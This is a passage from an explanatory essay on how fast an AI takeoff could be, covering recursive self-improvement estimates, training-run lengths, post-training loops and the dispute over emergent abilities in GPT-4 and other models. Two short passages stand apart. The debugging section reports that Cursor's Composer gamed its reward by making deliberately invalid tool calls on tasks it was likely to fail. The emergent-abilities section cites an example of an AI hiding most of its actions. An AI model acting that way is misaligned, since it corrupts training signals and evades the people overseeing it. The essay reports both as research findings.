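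*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test, in which AI agents were given a growing budget to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress more or less stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human labor cost an estimated $2,500 for each further 1% of speed, but its returns fell much more slowly. This suggests that more copies of present-day AI soon run out of useful things to try. A better AI might not have this problem, but adding copies alone may help less than their number implies.

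### Gains that depend on larger computers

Past software progress could also be a misleading guide to what is possible with a fixed stock of chips. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. They found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about an eighth as much compute as the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, about a 29th to reach a higher level, and about a 77th at the scale of leading models in 2017.

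If much of past progress came from ideas that only help at ever larger scales, progress would slow when the hardware stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates from the same research that pre-training algorithms have improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. As a rough illustration, using the slower rate would cut the language model estimate of r from 1.89 to about 0.84.

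This correction may be too harsh. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found ideas suited to larger computers because they expected to have them. With a fixed stock of chips, they might look for different ideas. The history of AI gives little evidence of how well this would work, since leading developers have rarely had to try it.

### Tasks that resist automation

So far, the model has assumed that AI can do all the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the earlier stage, when people still do some of it. For progress to keep accelerating, AI has to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough, and the computing power it needs for each task has to fall quickly enough. Taking over more tasks without using less computing power for each would only spread the same chips over more work.

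Each condition has its own version of r. To estimate r for the spread of automation, Tadepalli uses METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete. If research tasks vary in length the way METR's test tasks do, each doubling of that length automates about 60% of the work people still have to do. The resulting estimate is 3.45, well above 1. For the cost of running AI, the estimate is only 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52.

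Both conditions hold in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor and come from different periods. The more robust finding is that efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. The model leaves out any shortage of chips for experiments, which could make an explosion less likely. It also leaves out any AI whose research judgment far exceeds that of the best people, which could make one more likely.

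Cunningham and colleagues test instead whether AI progress could already keep accelerating without more people or chips. They calculate that this would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, so productivity would have had to rise about ninefold. Anthropic staff had reported that a recent model made them about four times as productive, or 9% a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think even that is probably an overestimate.

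They also think the benefit per point is increasing, so a later model could cross the threshold, though perhaps only briefly. Suppose two parts of training each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that part's compute to zero, training would become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst a "growth spurt", and an observer could easily mistake one in progress for the start of an explosion.

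### Experiments and company data that could settle r

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of compute and comparing their progress, which would directly measure how much a shortage of chips slows them down. They also propose testing whether improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones. If they do, AI researchers could make progress with small experiments. But a convincing test at the largest scale would need enough compute for a leading model's training run, so few organizations could carry it out.

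Cunningham and colleagues suggest some cheaper options. A company could vary the amount of AI labor on a project instead of the number of people. It could also ask its research managers how much faster they would work with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. If the managers predicted large gains from staff alone, that would support the case for an explosion, but their answers would be guesses, and a doubling is a far smaller change than full automation.

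Companies probably already have the most useful data in their records. Tadepalli calculates that knowing how fast AI is becoming more efficient would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the two conditions hold, more than all the other inputs combined. To estimate r properly, outsiders would also need to know how companies divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labor, and how much each input has grown. Measuring efficiency at several model sizes would show how much of the progress depends on larger computers.

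OpenAI may already have run something close to the right experiment. In July 2026 it reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Researchers could begin to measure what a much larger AI workforce adds if OpenAI also published how fast its algorithms improved before and after that increase, and how its staff and experiments changed over the same period.

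## How short one round of improvement can become

The equation that Chan and colleagues use treats improvement as continuous, as if every small gain went straight back into research. In practice, a developer designs, trains and tests a model before using it to work on the next one. Ord calls the length of one such round the generation time, and thinks forecasters have neglected it. It bears directly on whether takeoff could last days, because a round that takes three months can't be completed within a week.

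### Ord's theorem

When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker, the sound also builds in rounds. If the two are 30 meters apart, it gets louder about every tenth of a second, the time it takes to cross the gap. Listeners rarely notice steps that short, so a continuous equation describes the squeal well enough. A round of AI development can last months, and Ord shows that this changes which kinds of growth are possible.

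Write Aₙ for an AI system's ability after n rounds, and f(Aₙ) for the gain that a system of that ability makes in the next round. Then

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ).

Suppose the gain equals the square of the current ability. In a continuous model, ability then becomes infinite at a definite date, marked on a graph by a vertical asymptote, a line the curve approaches as it rises without limit. In rounds, a system that starts at 2 goes to 6, then 42, then 1,806, then about 3.3 million. This outgrows every exponential, but it never becomes infinite. As long as rounds can't get shorter than some minimum, only a finite number can end before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so ability stays finite under any other rule for the gains too.

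An asymptote therefore requires rounds to shorten fast enough that their total length is finite. If rounds last one month, then half a month, a third, a quarter and so on, their total length grows without limit, so only finitely many fit before any given date. If the first round lasts one month and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit within two months.

Ord's theorem puts the two requirements together. Let Tₙ be the length of round n and ΔAₙ the gain it brings. Ability has a vertical asymptote if and only if all the rounds together take a finite time and all the gains together add up to infinity:

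Σ Tₙ < ∞ and Σ ΔAₙ = ∞.

Ord calls the requirement on time the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who puzzled over infinitely many steps in a finite time, and the requirement on gains the boundlessness condition. Both must hold. Even astronomical gains produce no asymptote if the length of round n shrinks only as 1/n. But if it shrinks slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, ability becomes infinite in a finite time even when the gains dwindle as 1/n.

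An example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, published in 1985, meets both conditions. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI running on those computers takes over the work of speeding them up. The first doubling takes two years. The AI then thinks twice as fast, so the next takes one year, and the one after that six months:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

By the eleventh doubling, though, the AI would have 17 hours to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips. Ord points out that chip factories can't work nearly that fast, and that each past doubling has needed more labor and money than the last.

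Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time per round of improvement can get arbitrarily close to zero, and considers it plausible that growth would instead go through several phases. At first, people would drive ordinary exponential growth. As AI took over the work, rounds would get shorter and the growth rate would rise. Once rounds couldn't get any shorter, growth would be exponential again but much faster, and it would eventually level off as the system ran out of room to improve. The speed of the fast exponential phase depends on how short a round can get. If each round brings a tenfold gain, a 100,000-fold gain takes five rounds, which is five days if the shortest round is a day and 15 months if it is three months.

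Adding researchers doesn't remove this limit. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) includes a fixed delay, τ, in a continuous model. A number R compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder, and when R is above 1, a small extra gain in ability amplifies itself. However much research effort the developer adds, the rate of amplification can't exceed ln R / τ. If R is 2 and the delay is three months, the extra gain can double no faster than every three months. For it to double every day with the same delay, R would have to be about 10^27. The limit applies to the self-amplifying part of progress, so a large workforce could still speed up the rest.

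### Five years of progress in a week

A takeoff in days needs no asymptote. Ability only has to go up a great deal before growth levels off, which takes either very short rounds or very large gains in each. If every round multiplies effective compute by g, and the total gain has to reach G within D days, a round can last at most

D × log g / log G.

Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so five years of progress is a 100,000-fold gain. To fit that gain into a week, a developer needs five rounds of 34 hours if each round increases effective compute tenfold. If each round only doubles it, the developer needs 17 rounds of about ten hours. With 10% gains, the developer needs 121 rounds of 83 minutes.

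The loops that build hardware are far too slow for a takeoff in days. Ord's example is that replacing extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest features on today's chips, would take decades. Building with existing chips is faster. According to *AI data centers*, a database that the research group Epoch AI compiles from satellite images and permits, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Epoch AI also finds that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is very fast for construction, but it is growth of only about 2% a week.

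### Training runs get faster, and developers make them bigger

The time a training run takes is the number of operations divided by the speed of the hardware:

time = operations / (chips × peak speed per chip × utilization).

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips actually achieve, since they spend part of their time waiting for data. Epoch AI puts it at around 30% to 50% for large runs. For GPT-4, Epoch AI estimates about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, though it labels the figure low-precision. OpenAI's original run in 2022 took 90 to 100 days. An Nvidia H100 can do about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second at 16-bit precision, so 100,000 of them at 40% utilization would get through the same work in

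2.1 × 10^25 / (100,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 530,000 seconds,

or about six days. At 30% utilization it would take eight days, and at 50% five.

Larger sites could in principle do it faster still. Epoch AI lists Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis, as equivalent to nearly 1.5 million H100s. If all that capacity could work efficiently on one run, which is far from obvious, it could train a GPT-4-size model in roughly ten hours. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could do 23 such runs a month, and expects a site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 a month by the end of 2027. These figures count runs done side by side, which are very useful for experiments but don't show that the Atlanta site could finish one model in 31 hours and use it to design the next.

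Developers can therefore now reproduce a given level of ability quickly, but the newest models still take months to train because developers have used the extra hardware to make them bigger. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run for GPT-4.5, a later and larger OpenAI model, lasted 90 to 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. On the assumptions above, that is enough computing to train GPT-4 between 6 and 27 times. Epoch AI also found, from data on 38 models, that frontier training runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020.

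Epoch AI expects the lengthening to stop, for a reason that also matters for takeoff. Suppose a developer wants a model ready by a certain date. Starting a month earlier buys another month of computation, but commits the developer to older chips and algorithms. For a run of L years, effective compute is proportional to

L × e^(−gL),

where g is the combined growth rate of hardware and algorithms. This is largest when L = 1/g. Algorithms improve about threefold a year and computing power per dollar about 1.35-fold, so g is ln(3 × 1.35), or 1.4, and the best length is 0.71 years. That matches Epoch AI's central estimate of 8.6 months (its interval runs from 6 to 14). On recent trends, frontier runs would reach this limit around May 2027, give or take a couple of years.

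If algorithms improved faster, the best length for a training run would fall. At ten times the present rate of algorithmic progress, the same formula gives 32 days. At 260 times, it gives 31 hours, which is short enough for tenfold rounds to fit into a week. Eth and Davidson likewise argue in their Forethought paper, though without these numbers, that developers choose how long to train and would have a strong reason to finish sooner during an explosion, since a model that took months to train would be obsolete by the time it was ready.

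On a fixed stock of chips, a 34-hour run does only about a 64th of the computation of a 90-day run, so software has to become about 64 times more efficient to produce an equally good model in that time. If the developer also wants the first new model to represent a tenfold gain, software has to improve about 640-fold before the first short run starts. Under the formula, very short runs are best only if progress is already very fast, so the formula can't explain how progress got that fast.

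### How much retraining slows an explosion

A developer could shorten training runs gradually. In Eth and Davidson's example, a developer whose training becomes 30 times more efficient could make runs three times shorter and use the remaining factor of ten to train a better model. If each run is somewhat shorter than the last, run times could keep falling toward zero, so they think retraining would delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it.

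Davidson estimated the delay from retraining in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). On his central assumptions, software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. Retraining adds a sixth doubling, which the developer uses to halve the length of the training run instead of to improve the model. That slows the acceleration by only about 20%. In an aggressive scenario where one doubling would have been enough, retraining raises the number to two, so it slows the acceleration most in the scenarios that a takeoff in days relies on.

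This calculation assumes that training runs have been getting shorter all along. Davidson also built a simple simulation in which AI takes over research while a run still takes 100 days. Software starts out improving about ten times as fast as it did in early 2025. The explosion reaches its asymptote in about five months without retraining and 16 months with it. Under the most extreme settings he tried, it takes 1.3 months without retraining and 4.6 months with it. If runs start at 30 days instead of 100, the 4.6 months falls to 3.2.

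None of these results is close to a week, although progress at the very end is much faster than the average, as in any model with an asymptote. They also raise a problem for predictions of a sudden takeoff, because the more abruptly AI takes over research, the less time developers will have had to shorten their training runs, and the more retraining will slow later progress. However, Davidson's simulation leaves out improvements that don't require a new base model, and he thinks these could allow a very fast takeoff if they were large enough.

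### Post-training as a fast loop

Post-training is the most promising way to avoid long training runs, because a developer can keep improving an existing model. OpenAI's first reasoning models gained a lot from it. Epoch AI assumes that their extra training used between 1% and 30% as much compute as training the underlying models did. If the underlying model took 90 days to train, the extra training would take about one day to four weeks on the same chips. The round also includes the time OpenAI's researchers needed to work out how to do the extra training.

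The coding company Cursor has cut one round of improvement to its coding model, Composer, to about five hours, which would allow about 33 rounds in a week. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the process. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people using the current version, turns their reactions into rewards, and uses those to adjust the model's weights. It then tests the new version for unexpected damage and releases it if the results are good.

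So far the gains are small. In a comparison with live users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in people's code rose by about 2%, dissatisfied replies from users fell by about 3%, and Composer's responses came 10% faster. Jackson and colleagues don't say how many rounds produced these figures. A 100,000-fold gain in effective compute in a week would require an improvement of about 42% in every five-hour round. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the reported gains seem far smaller than that.

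Cursor's loop also has to wait for people. Users currently respond within an hour or so, and Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to arrive more slowly as the model takes on longer tasks. An AI company could avoid the wait by training on problems that a computer can check, such as whether a program runs faster. This approach would suit AI research better than most other work.

Bigger gains from post-training have taken longer. Cursor describes Composer 2.5 as substantially more intelligent than Composer 2, although it built both on the same base model, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese developer Moonshot. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, dates Composer 2 to March 2026, about two months before Composer 2.5. That is quick for a new generation, but each round would have to be about 40 times shorter to fit a series of tenfold improvements into a week.

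Post-training may also take longer as developers rely on it more. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, partly because it was in a hurry and could get more out of post-training. But Epoch expected OpenAI to return to training with more compute once it had learned how to scale up post-training. Eth and Davidson noted in 2025 that post-training was getting longer as it became more important to a model's abilities.

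### Changes that need no training

Developers can improve an AI system without any training by rewriting its scaffold, the software around the model that gives it instructions, tools and ways to check its work. Ord estimates that the shortest rounds of this kind of improvement take seconds. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis of techniques that include scaffolding, fine-tuning and better prompts. A single technique often improved performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and occasionally as much as a hundredfold increase, though only in particular areas. Ord expects an agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold to run out of improvements quickly if the model inside stays the same.

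The table compares the loops by what each would have to deliver for a 100,000-fold gain in a week.

| Loop | Length of one round | Rounds in a week | Gain needed per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a large data center | Under 2 years | None | |
| Training a frontier model | 3 months or more | None | |
| GPT-4-size run on 100,000 H100s | 6 days | 1 | 100,000-fold |
| Post-training at Cursor's pace | 5 hours | 33 | 42% |
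| Scaffold changes, one a minute | 1 minute | 10,080 | 0.11% |

The developer would have to find more than 10,000 small gains of 0.11% in a row, each adding to the ones before it.

A developer can also improve a model's answers immediately by using more computation when it runs, letting it think for longer or attempt a problem many times. But on a fixed stock of chips, using ten times as much computation for each answer leaves room for only a tenth as many AI researchers. Reducing the computation the model needs is better for the feedback loop, because halving it doubles the number of AI researchers the same day. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of a given level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, partly because of better hardware. Even at 900-fold a year, the price halves only every five weeks. A 100,000-fold drop in a week would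 require prices to fall 88 times faster.

Chan and colleagues conclude that nobody has direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow an explosion, or on how much these workarounds could help. That seems right. Some improvement loops are already fast enough for a takeoff in days, but nobody has demonstrated a fast loop that keeps producing large gains.

### Experiments, debugging and testing

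Even if training took no time, a round would include other work, much of which has to happen in order. More chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that each experiment contains computations that must wait for earlier ones.

A million AI researchers also have to divide up the work and learn from one another's results. Trammell expects them to be much better at this than people, since they can share code and start with identical knowledge. He expects a large one-time gain, then a limit that only further research can raise. If methods for working in parallel improve as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual forecasts of an explosion hold. If they improve more slowly, the explosion takes longer, or research speeds up once and then stops accelerating.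 Researchers have barely begun to measure which is true.

Thinking is the easiest part of a round of improvement to speed up. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that new ideas come one after another, so adding copies of an AI doesn't help, but running one AI faster does. The faster AI would still have to wait for experiments.

Debugging is less predictable. Composer learned to make deliberately invalid requests to its tools on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor had been discarding those examples instead of penalizing them. Later it began asking users questions to avoid risky edits. Cursor's staff had to notice both habits, work out the cause and change the reward. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which take experienced people hours or days. An AI that could do all of a researcher's work could by definition complete these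 tasks, and probably faster, but it would still have to run the corrected version to see whether the fix worked.

A developer in a hurry could skip some testing. Cursor doesn't, even with a five-hour loop, because an update sometimes makes the model worse unexpectedly. If five rounds fill a week, a flaw missed in the first can affect all the rest, and repeating one failed round takes a fifth of the week. If experiments, debugging and tests take one day per round in total and everything else is instantaneous, seven rounds fit into a week, and each has to improve effective compute more than fivefold.

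Takeoff in days is most plausible if a very short training run produces a very large gain. Suppose someone found the brain-like algorithm that Byrnes thinks is possible, and it needed only the 10^24 operations that Davidson and Houlden assume for a human lifetime of learning. Then 100,000 H100s could train it in about seven hours, and a developer could train several generations in a week without new chips. This calculation assumes that the chips could share the work efficiently, which is uncertain for an algorithm nobody has seen. It also excludes the time spent finding the algorithm, including any failed experiments.

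## Whether GPT-4's gains were sudden

No AI takeoff has been observed, so people arguing about how fast one would be often cite the biggest jumps in AI capability so far. GPT-4 is the most famous example. Its arrival in March 2023 seemed sudden to much of the public, and OpenAI reported that it scored in the top 10% of test takers on the American bar exam. Today's models, which prove new mathematical theorems, far surpass it, but GPT-4 is still worth studying because OpenAI published many of its scores and explained which of them the company had predicted.

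### What improved and what barely moved

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, on exams for people and on AI benchmarks. The exams include the AMC 10 and AMC 12, two mathematics contests for high school students. The benchmarks include MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The report also compares the models on problems from Codeforces, a site for competitive programmers.

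| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (out of 400) | 213 | 298 |
| MMLU | 70.0% | 86.4% |
| HumanEval | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| GSM8K | 57.1% | 92.0% |
| AP Calculus BC (grades 1 to 5) | 1 | 4 |
| AMC 12 (out of 150) | 30 | 60 |
| AMC 10 (out of 150) | 36 | 30 |
| GRE Writing (out of 6) | 4 | 4 |
| AP English Language (grades 1 to 5) | 2 | 2 |
| Codeforces rating | 260 (below 5th percentile) | 392 (below 5th percentile) |

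Some of these gains are large. The share of wrong answers on GSM8K fell from 43% with GPT-3.5 to 8% with GPT-4, and on the AP calculus exam GPT-3.5 got the lowest grade and GPT-4 the second highest. But GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 on the GRE writing test or on either of two AP English exams, and nearly all Codeforces competitors would have beaten both models. GPT-4 did slightly worse on the AMC 10, but the difference amounts to a single question and is probably noise. Both models scored below the 37.5 points that an empty answer sheet earns, since the contest gives 1.5 points for each of its 25 questions left blank.

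The size of the jump also depends on which earlier system GPT-4 is compared with. On HumanEval, GPT-4 scored 67.0%, which was 41 points above Google's language model PaLM (26.2%), 19 points above GPT-3.5 (48.1%) and 1 point above GPT-3.5 with an add-on called CodeT (65.8%). On DROP, a reading test, an older specialized system still beat GPT-4 by 88.4 to 80.9. GPT-4 was a single general model that could now match or beat most of the best specialized systems, so it stood out from them more for its breadth than for its lead on any one test.

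Two things could have widened the 35-point gap between the models on GSM8K. OpenAI had mixed some of the benchmark's training problems into GPT-4's pre-training data. Its results table also lists step-by-step prompting, which helps with this kind of problem, only for GPT-4.

### The bar exam percentile

OpenAI put GPT-3.5 at about the 10th percentile on the bar exam and GPT-4 at about the 90th. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found no source for these percentiles in OpenAI's documents. GPT-4's score is near the 90th percentile on a chart for the February exam in Illinois, but most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. Compared with July's candidates, GPT-4 was at about the 68th percentile. Martínez estimates that it was at the 62nd among first-time takers, and at the 42nd on the essays. Among those who passed, it was at the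 45th percentile according to the paper's tables, or the 48th according to its abstract.

Even the essay score is doubtful. The graders were lawyers, but they had no training in marking the bar exam and did not report using a formal rubric. Martínez did reproduce the multiple-choice score.

These corrections lower GPT-4's percentile on the bar exam, but they do little to reduce its gain over GPT-3.5. Martínez puts GPT-3.5 at the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates, so GPT-4 still gained 60 percentile points.

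Percentiles can make steady progress look abrupt, however, because most candidates score near the middle. In Martínez's conversion table, rising from 210 to 250 points moves a candidate from the 1st percentile to the 14th, and another 40 points moves them to the 53rd. Martínez also tested GPT-4 on the multiple-choice questions with two prompts. It answered 70.9% correctly with a bare prompt and 79.5% with a carefully designed one. This difference moved the same model from the 64th percentile of first-time candidates to the 87th.

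GPT-3.5's answers to individual questions were also much better than its percentile suggests. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022), published about three months before GPT-4 came out, tested GPT-3.5 on the multiple-choice part. The model did far better than the 25% expected from guessing and trailed human candidates by about 17% on average. In a few subjects, including evidence and torts, it nearly matched them.

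### What OpenAI predicted

During training, developers track a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next fragment of text. The lower the probability the model gave to the fragment that actually came next, the higher the loss. OpenAI assumed that loss depends on training compute, C, according to

L(C) = aC^b + c.

Here c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and b is negative, so the rest shrinks as compute grows. If b were −0.05, each tenfold increase in compute would remove 11% of what remained above c, and a ten-thousandfold increase would remove 37%.

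OpenAI fitted this curve to small models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made its prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without looking at any partial results. GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data, was very close to the prediction.

OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve HumanEval problems, this time from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group, the one OpenAI chose to show, and nearly as accurate for most of the others. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

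Extrapolating from small models' success rates works only for problems that those models solve at least occasionally. It is therefore least useful for predicting abilities that small models lack altogether, which are the most likely source of an unwelcome surprise. OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, for example, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI did not report advance predictions for the bar exam or the other human exams.

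Finding such a curve also takes a lot of work. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained very small language models with many different combinations of settings, such as how strongly each batch of data adjusts the network. They could not fit a reliable curve with only 4 or 16 combinations for each model size, but they got an accurate one with 256. Some of the unpredictability that other researchers have reported may therefore come from badly tuned small models.

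None of these predictions involves time. OpenAI's curve relates loss to compute, and would look the same whether the company had spent that compute in a week or over ten years. The successful predictions make it less likely that one big training run will produce something wildly unexpected, but they put no limit on how fast a developer could increase compute.

### How steady gains can produce an abrupt score

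Loss can fall smoothly while a test score stays flat and then rises sharply. One reason is that loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it can hide changes in the loss on the few fragments that matter for a particular task. Another is that many tests give no credit for an answer that is nearly right.

Suppose a task has 20 steps, and a single mistake ruins it. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the task about 12% of the time (0.9^20). At 99% per step, it completes the task about 82% of the time. The table below shows five generations of a model, each making half as many mistakes as the one before.

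| Success on each step | Average mistakes in 20 steps | Chance of completing all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 1% |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 97.5% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 98.75% | 0.25 | 78% |

Mistakes fall by the same proportion with each generation, but the share of tasks completed rises from almost none to most within three generations. A small test makes the change look even sharper. With 50 such tasks, the first model has a 56% chance of completing none, so it may appear to lack the ability entirely.

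All-or-nothing scoring can make steady improvement look much more dramatic, but it doesn't shorten the time the improvement takes. On a 20-step task, going from 12% to 82% success requires the error rate on each step to fall tenfold, from 10% to 1%. On a 200-step task, the same rise comes later, as the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, which is also a tenfold fall. If the error rate halves once a year, the rise takes a little over three years in both cases. To fit it into a week, a developer would have to halve the error rate about every two days.

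The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model can't repair them. A model that learned to check its own work might improve more abruptly, because it could then complete tasks that a single early mistake used to ruin.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Before GPT-4 came out, researchers were arguing about whether larger models gain abilities suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it couldn't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In the GPT-3 family, for example, scores on arithmetic problems with two- and three-digit numbers stayed near zero until the models reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), and then rose sharply.

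GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that the model's design was at fault. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same general design and much more compute, so GPT-3's failure did not show that the approach couldn't work.

Wei and colleagues themselves found that on six tasks where scores were flat, the models' loss on the correct answers was already improving, so all-or-nothing scoring was hiding some progress. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tasks. They also noted that the model size needed to beat chance can vary, since a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did so on 14 tasks where GPT-3, with 175 billion, had not.

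In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo developed the scoring explanation much further in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They had GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Larger models seemed to acquire the skill suddenly when they counted only perfect answers, but the improvement was smooth when they scored the same answers by how many fragments were wrong. Even with strict scoring, a bigger set of test questions showed that the smallest models did better than chance.

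Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that had supplied many of the reported jumps. Over 92% of its claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the right option first. When they rescored LaMDA, a Google model family, by how much probability it gave to the right option, its jumps disappeared. Some of the other jumps may be due to chance, since by their count BIG-Bench has nearly 90,000 combinations of task, scoring method and model family in which one could appear.

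Schaeffer and colleagues' best evidence may be that they could create jumps on purpose. They trained image-recognition networks that improved steadily. When they gave a network credit only for classifying several images in a row correctly, a sudden "ability" appeared. This shows that scoring can make steady improvement look sudden, but not that it explains every sudden gain, and they explicitly did not claim that models never gain abilities suddenly. Quanta Magazine (2024) reported that other scientists thought the work did not rule out real emergence.

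The most direct reply came from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models on the same data and gave them 12 tests. On eight, scores improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four, which included MMLU and GSM8K, the models did no better than guessing until their loss dropped to about 2.2, whatever their size. For the two exam-style tests among these four, the threshold still appeared when Du and colleagues measured the probability that the models gave to the right answer, a smooth measure of the kind Schaeffer and colleagues recommend.

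That is good evidence that scoring doesn't explain everything. But Du and colleagues also report that scores climbed gradually once the models had passed the threshold. When an ability appears only past a threshold, it is harder to predict what the next model will be able to do, but that doesn't imply that the ability will go from nothing to mastery in one step.

Some tasks also have a provable threshold. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a model cannot solve at a given difficulty unless it has enough layers, whatever the scoring method. It is much less clear whether many useful abilities work like this.

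Work from 2025 and 2026 has made the evidence less clear. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier experiment and found that only 18 improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. Some of the other 28 improved suddenly, but others had scores that were noisy, showed no trend or got worse, so a lack of smooth improvement doesn't necessarily mean a sudden gain. Scores on one test of common sense followed an erratic trend in one experiment and a clean one in another.

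*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of small models' output, including word length and vocabulary, change abruptly together, which the scoring method alone would not explain. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) summarizes other research as finding that task scores often follow simple trends in controlled experiments but that these trends frequently break down in realistic conditions. The book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

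Part of the disagreement is about what should count as a sudden gain. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, raises the question of whether an ability is still emergent if a finer measure shows it growing smoothly. The finer measure is more useful to forecasters because it gives earlier warning. But sometimes an all-or-nothing score better reflects the practical consequences. A program with one fatal bug doesn't run, and Yudkowsky gives the similar example of an AI that can hide 95% of its actions, but not all of them. Such an ability could come as a shock to everyone else even if its developer had seen it coming for years.

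Even if an ability does appear abruptly at some level of compute, how soon it appears depends on how fast compute grows. The two PaLM models on either side of the jump in the word-meaning test differed about tenfold in training compute. At the growth rate that Davidson and colleagues estimate, effective compute takes about a year to grow that much. If it doubled every day, which is their speculative upper estimate, the same increase would take a little over three days. Emergence could therefore make a very fast takeoff harder to foresee, but it would not by itself make takeoff fast.

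### Three and a half months in public, years in development

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, 104 days later. Many people saw AI go from failing the bar exam to passing it comfortably in that time, so it was natural to think AI was progressing that fast.

The interval between ChatGPT and GPT-4 mostly reflects when OpenAI chose to release them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, about three months before ChatGPT's release. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe it that month, and kept testing and adjusting it until the launch. OpenAI says it spent six months making GPT-4 safer.

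GPT-4 also needed far more compute than its predecessors. OpenAI has not published the amount, though it credits "more data and more computation" for the progress of its GPT models. Wei and colleagues list the largest GPT-3 model at 3.1 × 10^23 operations, and Epoch AI roughly estimates GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25, nearly 70 times as many. People need a long time to assemble the chips, data and software for such a run. The roughly thousand days between the releases of GPT-3 and GPT-4 are therefore a better guide to the pace of development than the 104 days between ChatGPT and GPT-4, though they also include the months of testing.

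The delay between training and release can also mislead people in the opposite direction. For seven months, anyone who judged the state of AI by public products underestimated it. With the same delay, the public would see nothing of a week-long takeoff until it was over.

### What GPT-4 can and can't tell us about takeoff

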